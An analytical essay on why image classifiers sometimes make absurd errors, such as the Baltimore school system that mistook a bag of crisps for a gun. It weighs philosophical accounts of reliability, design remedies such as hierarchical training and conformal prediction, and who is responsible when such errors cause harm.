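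Reporting an error rate may be better than choosing between "bad luck" and "systematic". Engineers could photograph the mislabelled cube 100 times with small changes in position and lighting. If the network labels it "hippopotamus" once, the error is fairly isolated, but if it does so 60 times, that would indicate a serious weakness. They should then repeat the test with other cubes, because a network that mislabels one photograph in 100 of every cube also has a systematic fault.

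### Durán's other conditions

The second condition makes reliability depend on context. A face recognition program may be reliable until people start wearing surgical masks. Durán says we should then suspend our trust in it until people stop wearing masks or somebody adapts the program, just as we distrust our eyes in fog without distrusting them in general. This is sensible when we can name the condition that causes the errors. For example, hikers could have stopped using Microsoft's service on pictures of green hillsides. The advice is less helpful when a dragonfly in a clear photograph is labelled "skunk", because nobody knows which other photographs to avoid.

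The third condition requires us to revise our judgement that an algorithm is reliable if better evidence undermines the evidence that convinced us. Durán discusses a network whose makers claimed that it could identify criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. It matched features such as the curve of the mouth, with no support from any theory of crime. He argues that we should replace this standard with one that excludes facial traits and draws on social, psychological or economic theories. But a program that receives only faces cannot meet the new standard. In this case the condition corrects our judgement but does not make the algorithm reliable, which seems to support Humphreys.

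The fourth condition lets the relevant community override earlier judgements about an algorithm. Durán's example is NarxCare, a program that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Doctors could have found the mistake by checking her medical history, and Durán thinks such checks can preserve trust in the program for other patients. He acknowledges that checking every answer would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, so he reserves these checks for critical cases.

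People must then recognise which cases are critical. They can do this when a program flags a patient for misusing drugs, but they get no warning from a plausible diagnosis of meningitis. Grote and colleagues raise the broader concern that computational reliabilism relies on experts and established standards, yet machine learning often unsettles those standards. People debate, for instance, how much judges should rely on a computer's risk estimates. The theory may therefore presuppose the understanding of these models that it is supposed to provide.

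### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) thinks that a good record is not enough for us to trust a classifier, even if it has never made an absurd error. He argues that we should trust an answer only if we are in a position to know that it is right. On a popular view, knowledge requires that we could not easily have been wrong, which philosophers call the safety condition. If a stopped clock shows 8:14 and you look at it at 8:14, your belief about the time is true, but you would have been wrong if you had looked a minute later.

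One of Vandenburgh's examples is a network that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. Even when its diagnosis is right, it could easily have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient who was standing differently.

In symbols, let $w$ be the actual situation and $d(w,w')$ its distance from another possible situation $w'$. A belief based on the classifier's label is safe if the label is correct in every situation $w'$ where

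$$d(w,w') < \epsilon \quad \text{and the classifier gives the same label.}$$

This distance depends on how easily a situation could have happened, not on how much two pictures' colour values differ. Vandenburgh points out that moving a patient by a few centimetres changes many pixels, though it could easily have happened. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the copy would match the sick patient's X-ray perfectly, but the situation would normally be far-fetched. In the test for bad luck, similar conditions should likewise include changes that could easily occur in use, however many pixels they affect.

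The safety condition covers only situations in which the classifier gives the same label. Labelling a cube "hippopotamus" therefore counts against a correct "hippopotamus" label if the correctly labelled picture could easily have shown a cube, but it does not directly count against correct "cube" labels.

Whether such an error makes a label unreliable depends on where people use the classifier. Suppose it labels one cube in 10,000 "hippopotamus" and makes no other errors. In a zoo's photo archive, which has hardly any pictures of cubes, the label "hippopotamus" would nearly always be right. But if a toy warehouse took a million pictures of cubes and ten of toy hippopotamuses, the classifier would produce about 100 false "hippopotamus" labels and ten true ones. Its overall accuracy would be 99.99 per cent, but about 91 per cent of its "hippopotamus" labels would be wrong.

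For Vandenburgh, the importance of a strange error depends on how likely we are to meet it, not on how strange it is. People make errors that could look just as odd. In a famous example of Goldman's, a driver passes through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts and takes them for barns, which seems absurd if one thinks about what they are made of. Even when the driver sees a real barn there, they cannot know that it is one, but people elsewhere can still recognise barns. Similarly, a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples can still give us knowledge if an attack is unlikely.

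A reliabilist can accept all this as an account of knowledge but deny that trust requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes global reliability, how a process performs across its many uses, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the case at hand. The safety condition is a local one. A photo app can be useful if it is right often enough overall, even if some of its labels could easily have been wrong. Local reliability matters more for a medical diagnosis.

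### Does Humphreys demand certainty?

Durán worries that Humphreys expects more than any theory of knowledge can deliver, though he grants that Humphreys does not seem to ask for certainty outright. If one egregious error is enough to make an algorithm unreliable, hardly any algorithm will stay reliable for long. Given enough pictures, even an excellent classifier will probably make an absurd mistake, and so will a tired radiologist who reads enough scans.

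Durán also argues that the seriousness of an error depends on context. BenevolentAI, a company that uses AI to find medicines, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. The drug helped patients, but it can make people more susceptible to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for those with weak immune systems. Durán would still consider the algorithm reliable for other patients.

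Humphreys has a good reply to the charge that he demands certainty. He suggested limiting how strange an error may be, which rules out egregious errors but still allows any number of mild ones. A hospital can likewise accept a diagnostic program that sometimes confuses two similar infections but refuse to use one that confuses a tumour with an infection. Such a rule restricts the kind of error, although nobody can be certain that a program meets it.

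The disagreement arises partly because people use "reliable" to mean two different things. One absurd error among thousands of answers is weak evidence that a classifier will be right less often on pictures like those in its test, so Durán is right that we need not discard its accuracy figure. But the error does refute the assumption that the classifier's mistakes are always near misses. Someone who relied on that assumption has good reason to stop trusting the classifier, even if it is right 99 per cent of the time.

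## Can absurd errors be limited by design?

Humphreys suggested that a model should count as reliable only if its answers never stray too far from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs turn this into a rule for deciding which models to use. Let $g(X)$ be the model's answer for an input $X$, $t(X)$ an accurate answer, and $d$ the distance between the two. The model passes if

$$d\big(g(X),\, t(X)\big) \leq \delta \quad \text{for every input } X$$

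The distance comes from people's judgements of similarity, and the relevant scientific community sets the threshold $\delta$. If "box" is 1 away from "cube" and "hippopotamus" is 10 away, a threshold of 5 allows a classifier to call a cube a box but not a hippopotamus.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs find the rule appealing but raise two objections. First, nobody can be certain that a model meets it, because a finite test cannot cover every input. At best, engineers can report that they have not yet seen an answer beyond the threshold, which careful engineers may already do. Second, the rule could make us reject accurate models that occasionally make strange errors and use less accurate models that don't. This would be hard to justify where accuracy matters more to patients than the absence of strange errors.

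The first objection understates the problem for general-purpose classifiers. Attackers can make standard networks give a picture almost any label, so we already know that these networks break the rule for some inputs. A more practical rule would limit how often ordinary pictures cause errors beyond $\delta$, for example to one in 100,000. A large enough random test can provide evidence that a classifier meets this limit, but the limit doesn't protect against attackers. The strength of the second objection depends on how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier's errors milder.

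### Choosing the label with the lowest expected cost

The simplest remedy leaves the network unchanged and replaces the last step, in which the classifier returns the most probable label. Karthik and colleagues revived an old rule that instead returns the label with the lowest expected cost. If $C_{k,j}$ is the cost of answering $k$ when the truth is $j$, and $p_j$ is the network's probability for $j$, the expected cost of answering $k$ is

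$$R(k) = \sum_j C_{k,j}\, p_j$$

Suppose a network gives "hippopotamus" a probability of 0.40, "cube" 0.35 and "box" 0.25. The penalty is 1 for confusing a cube with a box and 10 for confusing either with a hippopotamus.

| Answer | Cost if hippopotamus (0.40) | Cost if cube (0.35) | Cost if box (0.25) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippopotamus | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.00 |
| Cube | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4.25 |
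| Box | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.35 |

The rule returns "cube". An absurd error is still possible, because the picture might show a hippopotamus, but if the probabilities are accurate, the chance of one falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The chance of a correct answer also falls, from 40 to 35 per cent. This loss of accuracy is a small example of the sacrifice that Rathkopf and Heinrichs worry about.

But the rule fails if the network is confidently wrong. If the picture shows a cube but the network gives "hippopotamus" a probability of 0.99, "cube" 0.006 and "box" 0.004, the expected cost of "hippopotamus" is only 0.10, while "cube" and "box" each cost about 9.90. The rule then returns "hippopotamus".

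Karthik and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the costs are heights in a tree of labels and one label has a probability above one half. Let $i$ be that label, $j$ any other label, and $h$ the height of their lowest common ancestor. Labels outside the branch below this ancestor add the same amount to the expected cost whether we answer $i$ or $j$. Labels within the branch add at least $h\,p_i$ if we answer $j$, and at most $h(1-p_i)$ if we answer $i$. Since $p_i$ is above one half, $i$ always has the lower expected cost.

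Modern networks often assign more than half of the probability to their top label. In tests on two image collections, the rule therefore made errors only slightly milder, with very little loss of accuracy. It had a larger effect on the lower-ranked labels, which is useful when a person looks at the top five.

If the penalties for different errors are unequal enough, the rule can reject even a very confident answer. With a penalty of 1,000 for wrongly answering "hippopotamus" and 10 for missing a real one, it would return "cube" in the 0.99 case. But it would also miss every real hippopotamus that the network recognised with a confidence of 0.99 or less.

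### Penalising distant errors in training

Instead of correcting a network's answers afterwards, engineers can train it to make milder errors. The standard training penalty takes no account of which wrong label is in the lead. Bertinetto and colleagues split this penalty into one term for each step down the tree of labels and gave the steps different weights:

$$L = -\sum_{l} \lambda_l \,\ln p\big(C^{(l)} \mid C^{(l+1)}\big)$$

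Here $C^{(0)}$ is the correct label, $C^{(1)}$ is the category above it, and so on. Each term measures how well the network chose the right branch, given that it had reached the category above. The weights $\lambda_l$ shrink with depth, so choosing the wrong branch near the top adds a larger penalty than doing so near the bottom.

Suppose the tree first separates animals from shapes, with a weight of 1, and then separates cubes from boxes, with a weight of 0.5. If a picture of a cube gets a probability of 0.09 for "cube", 0.67 for "box" and 0.24 for "hippopotamus", the penalty is 1.34. Swapping the probabilities of "box" and "hippopotamus" raises the penalty to 1.76, so training discourages mistaking the cube for a hippopotamus more strongly than mistaking it for a box.

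The second method changes the target instead of the penalty. Normally, the target for a picture of a cube is a probability of 1 for "cube" and 0 for every other label. With soft targets, each label gets a share that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the correct one, such as 0.87 for "cube", 0.12 for "box" and 0.02 for "hippopotamus".

Bertinetto and colleagues tested both methods on a 608-label subset of ImageNet. A higher $\alpha$ makes the weights shrink faster with depth, and a lower $\beta$ gives nearby labels a larger share of the target.

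| Training | Error rate | Mean severity of errors | Mean severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.58% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted penalty, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 32.31% | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Weighted penalty, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 37.24% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft targets, $\beta = 5$ | 37.29% | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The stronger versions made the average error milder but added so many errors that the total severity rose. The added errors were mostly mild ones, as Karthik and colleagues had warned, and the number of severe errors stayed about the same. On photographs of 1,010 species, a gentle weighting lowered the mean severity of errors slightly, from 2.43 to 2.33, without raising the error rate.

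The methods can also make the network's confidence less accurate. Karthik and colleagues measured an average gap of 1.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on the ImageNet labels after standard training. With strong soft targets, the gap was 57 points, and it was still 11 after a standard correction. Combining such a network with the expected-cost rule would be risky, because the rule depends on reliable probabilities.

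Some newer methods make errors milder without adding more of them. *Hierarchical Deep Learning for Diatom Image Classification* (2025) compares two networks that identify diatoms, a group of microscopic algae. One predicts only the species, while the other also predicts broader groups such as genus and family. Each network misidentified 67 of 219 test pictures, but the first chose a species from the wrong family 21 times and the second 5 times.

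*H$^2$EDL* (2026) reports a smaller effect on photographs of aircraft. When its network misclassified an aircraft, it named the right manufacturer 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 38.9 per cent for a network trained without the hierarchy. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy. Both studies used closely related classes, so few of the errors they prevented would look absurd to most people.

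Using the hierarchy can even improve accuracy. *When Labels Have Structure* (Chan, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano, 2026) describes networks trained to assign probabilities to broad categories as well as to individual labels. The probability of a category includes everything below it in the hierarchy, and the training target is spread along the path from the correct label to the top. Accuracy rose in 15 of 18 combinations of network and image collection, by 4.66 per cent on average. The networks started from random weights and were trained on fairly small collections, where extra information about the labels may help most. The higher accuracy also does not show that the remaining errors were milder.

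Models that compare pictures with text can use a hierarchy without retraining. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* changes the descriptions that CLIP compares with each picture. The new descriptions led to fewer high-severity mistakes than the alternatives on four of five datasets. On the fifth, one alternative led to slightly fewer.

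Which of these methods works best is hard to tell because each study uses its own tree. *Hier-COS* (2025) warns that the common severity measures are difficult to compare across trees. For instance, a drop of 0.4 means something different in a tree with 13 levels than in one with five.

### Teaching a network which things people find similar

A tree only describes relations between labels. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to change how a network represents the pictures themselves. They noticed that networks capture similarities between closely related categories, such as dog breeds, much better than similarities between broad groups. One network represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits, probably because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

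If Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that strange errors occur because networks order the classes differently from people, correcting such similarities should make the errors milder. The method has three steps:

1. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a large model trained on pictures and text, called the teacher, and adjusted its representations to predict people's choices in the THINGS odd-one-out task. Its accuracy rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent, close to the limit set by disagreement between people.
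2. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet pictures into clusters. They then drew 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher estimate how likely people would be to pick each as the odd one out.
3. They trained other networks, called students, to match these probabilities. A penalty for large changes to the weights helped the students keep what they had already learned.

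The third step lets a limited set of human choices influence how a network treats a far larger collection of pictures. Before the training, a standard vision transformer matched people's choices in the THINGS task 34.9 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards, it matched them 60.5 per cent of the time. When the team skipped the first step and used an unadjusted teacher, the model matched them 47.5 per cent of the time, so the human judgements accounted for much of the gain.

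Muttenthaler and colleagues also collected new judgements from 473 people. On sets of three very different things, the same transformer's agreement with the majority rose from 36.1 to 67.7 per cent. The lizards moved closer to other animals.

The team measured the effect on classification by training a simple classifier on top of each network's representations. With one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved for every network on ImageNet-A, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the work appeared in *Nature*, Google DeepMind (2025) called it a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems".

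The ImageNet-A result is good evidence that the training prevents some accidental errors, many of which are absurd. It does not show whether the remaining errors became milder.

Making a model's similarity judgments more human-like may not help much against attacks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models and found only a weak average correlation between how closely they agree with people and how well they resist adversarial examples. Some measures of agreement did predict resistance well, so the type of agreement probably matters.

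### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

A classifier can also pass a picture to a person instead of returning a label. The expected-cost rule can include this option if human review is given a cost, say 3. In the first example, the lowest expected cost of any label is 4.25, so the classifier should pass the picture to a person. In the 0.99 case, "hippopotamus" has an expected cost of 0.10, so the classifier should return that label.

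Rejecting uncertain answers removes low-confidence errors but leaves confident ones. A separate check can catch some confident errors by comparing the picture with the training data to see whether it is unfamiliar. This check is well suited to teapots, random noise and overexposed photographs. It is less promising for a clear photograph of a dragonfly, because the training data probably contain many dragonflies and the classifier's label may be the only unusual thing.

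Rejecting pictures lowers coverage, meaning that the classifier labels fewer of them. If it would make three absurd errors per thousand pictures without rejection, and it rejects 50 per thousand, people will have to check at least 47 pictures that would not have caused an absurd error.

Attackers can also search for pictures that pass the check, as they often did successfully with the verifier built by Vashagh and Razavi-Far.

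### Returning several labels

A classifier that is unsure can return a set of labels instead of one. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses labelled pictures that the network has not trained on to decide which labels to include. Suppose the network gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.30 for 95 per cent of these pictures. For each new picture, the classifier then returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If the new pictures come from the same source as the labelled ones, this guarantees that, on average, at least 95 per cent of the sets will contain the correct label. The guarantee requires a small correction for the number of labelled pictures.

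In the example with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set would contain "hippopotamus" and "cube". This is a strange pair, but it includes the right answer, and the user can see from it that something is wrong. In the 0.99 case, however, the set would contain only "hippopotamus".

The guarantee allows such failures, because at 95 per cent, 50 sets per thousand may lack the correct label. A strong classifier probably makes only a few absurd errors per thousand pictures, so all of them could be among those 50. Engineers could demand 99.9 per cent, but they would need at least 999 labelled pictures to set the threshold, and many sets might become too long to be useful.

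Broader categories can shorten the sets. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) lets a set contain categories such as "dog" alongside individual labels, while keeping the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. The first must answer with a single category. For a picture that could show a cube or a hippopotamus, that category might be "object", which tells the user almost nothing. The second may combine several categories, so it could answer "hippopotamus or geometric shape". Its sets are smaller, but finding them requires a more complicated search.

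*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* also describes earlier work that bounds the distance between the prediction and the true label. This is close to Humphreys's proposal, except that the guarantee is statistical and does not cover every possible input. Such a guarantee is probably the most realistic way to limit accidental errors, but it does not cover attacks, because an attacker's pictures do not come from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

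According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), people shown a set of labels may also consider similar labels that are missing from it. This could help with ordinary errors, since someone who sees "box" may think of "cube". It is unlikely to help with absurd errors, because "hippopotamus" is more likely to make people think of "elephant" than of the correct label.

### Adversarial training

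Adversarial training is aimed directly at induced errors. During training, a program attacks each picture and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the attacked picture its correct label. In symbols, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that

$$\text{minimise } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x + r,\, y)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the training penalty, $x$ the picture, $y$ its correct label and $r$ a change no larger than $\epsilon$. The inner part finds the most harmful permitted change, and the outer part reduces the damage it does.

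This makes small attacks harder, including those that would produce an absurd label. But it does not seem to prevent accidental errors, judging by the low scores of robust networks on ImageNet-A. Bertinetto and colleagues also mention earlier evidence of a trade-off between resistance to attacks and ordinary accuracy, and suspect it is connected to the trade-off they found between accuracy and the severity of errors.

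Resistance to attacks also does not make a network classify pictures as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared four robust ImageNet classifiers with 60 people who chose between two categories for each picture. The classifiers predicted individual choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is about chance, while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. On pictures designed to make other models disagree, the four classifiers did better than chance but worse than people. Such pictures are much harder than ordinary photographs, so the figures do not show how often robust classifiers make absurd errors in normal use.

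Engineers who want protection against both accidents and attacks therefore cannot rely on a single kind of training. They could combine adversarial training with human-like similarities, but would have to test whether either undoes the other's benefits.

### Removing labels

Designers can rule out some absurd errors by removing labels the classifier does not need. If a warehouse stores only cubes and boxes, its engineers can delete "hippopotamus" from the label set. In the 0.99 case, the remaining probabilities of 0.006 and 0.004 become 0.60 and 0.40, and the classifier returns "cube". This works no matter how confident the network was in the deleted label, and an attacker who can change only the picture cannot restore it.

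If all the remaining labels are within $\delta$ of each other, the classifier meets Humphreys's limit for every picture that shows one of the things they name, without any testing. But it will mislabel anything else. For example, it will label a toy hippopotamus on the shelf as a cube or a box.

A hospital has less freedom to do this. A system that diagnoses neurological problems needs both "brain tumour" and "meningitis" as labels, because some patients have one and some have the other. The hospital can remove diagnoses that a patient's age or earlier tests rule out, but the remaining labels may still be very different from each other.

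## Who answers for an absurd error that does harm?

On 20 October 2025, police pointed guns at a 16-year-old student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because a computer program had mistaken a bag of crisps in his hand for a gun. Safety staff had cancelled the program's alert before anyone called the police, so it is not obvious who was to blame.

### The bag of crisps

The program, made by the company Omnilert, searches pictures from the county's school cameras for guns. When it finds a possible gun, Omnilert's own staff look at the picture and may forward it to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) explains what should happen next. Trained safety staff either confirm the alert and notify the police, or cancel it and take no further action. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information.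 The same statement gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The program's alert reaches the district |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

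According to the district, the principal did not know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reported that she had opened the alert from a text message, watched the linked video and enlarged the picture. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. But the students' lawsuit claims that she overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*.

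Officers handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen, and three friends, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officers detained all four but searched only one.

The Inspector General found no racial bias in the program, though Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts and train staff twice a year.

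In November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials and police officers. They allege negligence and false arrest, among other things, and want a court to stop the schools from using the program until training and procedures improve. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether the makers of such programs must answer for their mistakes. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Omnilert apologised to the students, but told WMAR-2 News that its program is meant to flag anything that could be a gun for people to review, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

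### Was it an absurd error?

An error can look much more reasonable to someone who sees the picture, as the chinchilla labelled "hamster" showed, so "gun" may be a less absurd label for a bag of crisps than the words alone suggest. The Inspector General concluded that the program had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A spokesperson for Omnilert blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Omnilert's reviewers had also thought the picture worth forwarding.

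Allen disagreed when police showed him the picture and told him it looked like a gun. According to the complaint, the three people who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps.

The error was therefore probably not radical, since people who saw the picture disagreed about it. It was probably not subtle either, because anyone looking for guns would notice an object held at hip height and consider it relevant. These conclusions are tentative, because the company and the students both have an interest in how gun-like the picture seems. A fairer test would be to show the picture to people who don't know the story and ask them what the student is holding.

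The program's confidence was 90 per cent, according to the complaint. Yet fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. This suggests that its confidence was a poor guide to how often there was a real threat, although the two figures measure slightly different things, because a police officer's gun could set off a correct alert that needs no response.

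The students' lawyer estimates that the county has 12 false alarms a day. The Inspector General counted 9,500 cameras, so each would raise a false alarm about once every two years. With that many cameras, even a very low error rate produces frequent false alarms, and the district needs a procedure for handling them.

### Strange errors in medicine

In Baltimore, reviewers could look at the picture and see the mistake within two minutes. Doctors often cannot check a program's diagnosis this way.

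A program that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis can hardly make a radical error, but it can still be wrong for a strange reason. *Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann and two colleagues, 2024, *Ethics and Information Technology*) mentions a program that diagnosed melanoma because of marks doctors had drawn on the skin. Calling a harmless mole melanoma is an ordinary error, but the trigger is subtle, like the snow behind the huskies.

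A program that chooses among hundreds of diseases can make radical errors in many more ways. Rathkopf and Heinrichs give the hypothetical case of a brain tumour diagnosed as meningitis, in which the patient might receive antibiotics while the tumour kept growing. They also expect radical errors from programs that read health records and predict an open-ended list of conditions.

Deliberate attacks could add to these errors. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued that health care offers motives and opportunities for attack. Insurers' payments can depend on what a scan appears to show, so a dishonest clinic could profit by altering one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also draw on this paper to note that medical data are scattered among many institutions and that hospital systems are hard to update. A hospital may therefore keep using a classifier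 long after researchers learn how to fool it.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs expect some of these attacks to cause strange errors. This seems doubtful in cases of fraud. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for removing a mole needs the label "melanoma", which nobody will question, whereas an absurd diagnosis would attract attention.

There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a radical misclassification by a medical program harmed a patient. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because trials of medical AI usually report the numbers of correct results, missed cases and false alarms, which don't show whether a wrong diagnosis was absurd. Researchers could easily show these errors by publishing every wrong diagnosis next to the correct one.

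### Could anyone have known?

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that strange errors can do harm for which nobody is to blame. Their argument has three steps:

1. People are culpable for harm only if they were aware of the probable consequences of their actions and of the moral significance of those consequences.
2. The engineers who build a classifier lack this awareness of its strange errors, because nobody can anticipate what these errors will be like or how large they will be.
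3. Ignorance is no excuse if people neglected to find something out. But without a theory of artefacts, no inquiry would have revealed the strange errors, so the engineers neglected nothing.

The third step uses an idea from the philosopher Holly Smith, who calls the failure to inquire a "benighting omission". If a doctor prescribes penicillin without reading the record that lists the patient's allergy to it, the doctor does not know the drug will do harm but is still to blame for not reading the record.

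The evidence on whether people can foresee errors showed that the second step is too strong for errors that follow from a network's known tendencies. The third step also leaves out what testing can achieve. A large random test can put an upper bound on the estimated rate of absurd errors, even if it can't show which ones will occur next. Engineers who skip such a test have neglected a useful inquiry.

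It is also unclear how precisely people must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. A driver who speeds past a school cannot know which child will step into the road, but is to blame for hitting one. The House of Lords reasoned similarly in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in, and the explosion badly burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the Lords held the employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child. By the same reasoning, a hospital may be responsible for a misdiagnosis even if nobody could have predicted the answer "meningitis".

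Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that their argument does not excuse everyone. Careful testing reveals ordinary errors, so engineers who test badly or ignore the results are to blame for the harm those errors do. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur must also allow for them when deciding how to use a classifier. Patients may need to hear about the risk of such errors before they consent to treatment, and developers or doctors who conceal it are to blame.

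Omnilert would gain little by arguing that it could not have foreseen its system mistaking a bag of chips for a gun, since it designed the system around human review of false alarms. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that the company had also claimed its program could tell guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports a similar error by another company's system, which later mistook a clarinet for a weapon.

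A second lawsuit against Omnilert concerns a gun that its program did not detect during a school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. The suit, brought by a survivor, alleges that Omnilert "knew, or reasonably should have known" that camera angles and lighting could cause failures, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. "Should have known" is a legal version of the point about neglected inquiry. Omnilert's chief executive has said that the gun was not visible to the cameras.

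Blame is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm, whether or not the program's error was strange. Rathkopf and Heinrichs note that one company may build a general network, another group may adapt it for medicine and a hospital may then use it. In Baltimore, the people involved included Omnilert's reviewers, the principal, the school's police officer and the officers who drew their guns. The lawsuit claims that those officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps but did not look at it first.

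### The doctor's position

Official guidelines often require a human to oversee medical AI, and in practice that person is usually the doctor. Herrmann and colleagues question whether doctors can fairly bear "ultimate human responsibility", by which they mean the end user's responsibility for countering a program's errors.

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about whether a patient has a tumour. The doctor can give reasons for her answer, but the program gives none, so she can only compare their track records. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, the program is right in 95 per cent of cases and the doctor in 85 per cent. If their errors are independent, she has only a 23 per cent chance of being right when they disagree.

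But the doctor also knows more than her overall record. She may recognise a textbook case, on which she is right 99 per cent of the time. She does not know how accurate the program is on such cases, because what is easy for her may be hard for it.

| Doctor's accuracy on such cases | Program's accuracy on such cases | Probability that the doctor is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 23% |
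| 99% | 95% | 84% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 9% |

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that people have predicted a network's mistakes in experiments, including one with ordinary photographs. They doubt that doctors could do the same, because the participants knew what the photographs showed. Medical images also look much more alike, and a doctor has not seen the program's training data, so she may not notice when a new scanner or contrast agent makes an image unlike that data.

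Programs that explain their answers are of limited help. A common kind of explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. If the map highlights tissue far from the suspected tumour, the program may have made a strange error, or it may have found a real sign of disease that doctors don't yet know. The map does not show why that tissue influenced the answer. Similar images from the training data would not settle the question either, because finding out whether a pattern is a coincidence takes research.

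Herrmann and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the doctor's responsibility in some uses, and say that manufacturers and health institutions could take on the rest. The right division depends on the use. For instance, a surgeon who receives a recommended stitching pattern during open-heart surgery has no time to study an explanation.

They go too far in saying that the disagreement between doctor and program can't be resolved rationally. A doctor can sometimes order another scan, and she can set the program's answer aside if it depends on something she has ruled out by examining the patient. They grant that their argument assumes no such further evidence is available. It seems fair to hold doctors responsible for seeking this evidence when the stakes are high, but not for errors it would not have exposed.

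### Compensation without blame

A patient harmed by an error needs help whether or not anyone is to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recommend compensation that does not depend on finding a culprit, while still trying to hold careless people to account. Compensation will not satisfy every victim. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which victims want someone punished but nobody deserves punishment.

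The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 goes some way towards what they recommend. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. The manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, which would make it easier for victims to be compensated when many people were involved.

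Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is unclear whether a classifier that makes one absurd error in 10,000 pictures is defective by this test. The manufacturer could argue that everyone expects occasional mistakes and that doctors make more of them, while the victim could reply that people don't expect absurd ones.

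Courts must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A radical error seems more likely to qualify than a near miss, because anyone who knows what the image shows can see that something went badly wrong. Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, but the victim shows that the defect or its role in the injury is likely, a court can presume it.

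However, manufacturers are exempt if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no inquiry can reveal strange errors, and manufacturers could use the same argument to avoid liability. The outcome will depend largely on whether courts treat the defect as the particular error or the classifier's tendency to make such errors. If it is the tendency, the exemption should fail, because researchers have known since at least 2013 that networks can give absurd labels to clear pictures. Member states can also withhold the exemption under certain conditions.

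The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. If police in an EU country detained students because of a false alarm, the directive could cover a diagnosed anxiety disorder, but not the detention itself. The students would have to seek compensation for the detention under other laws.

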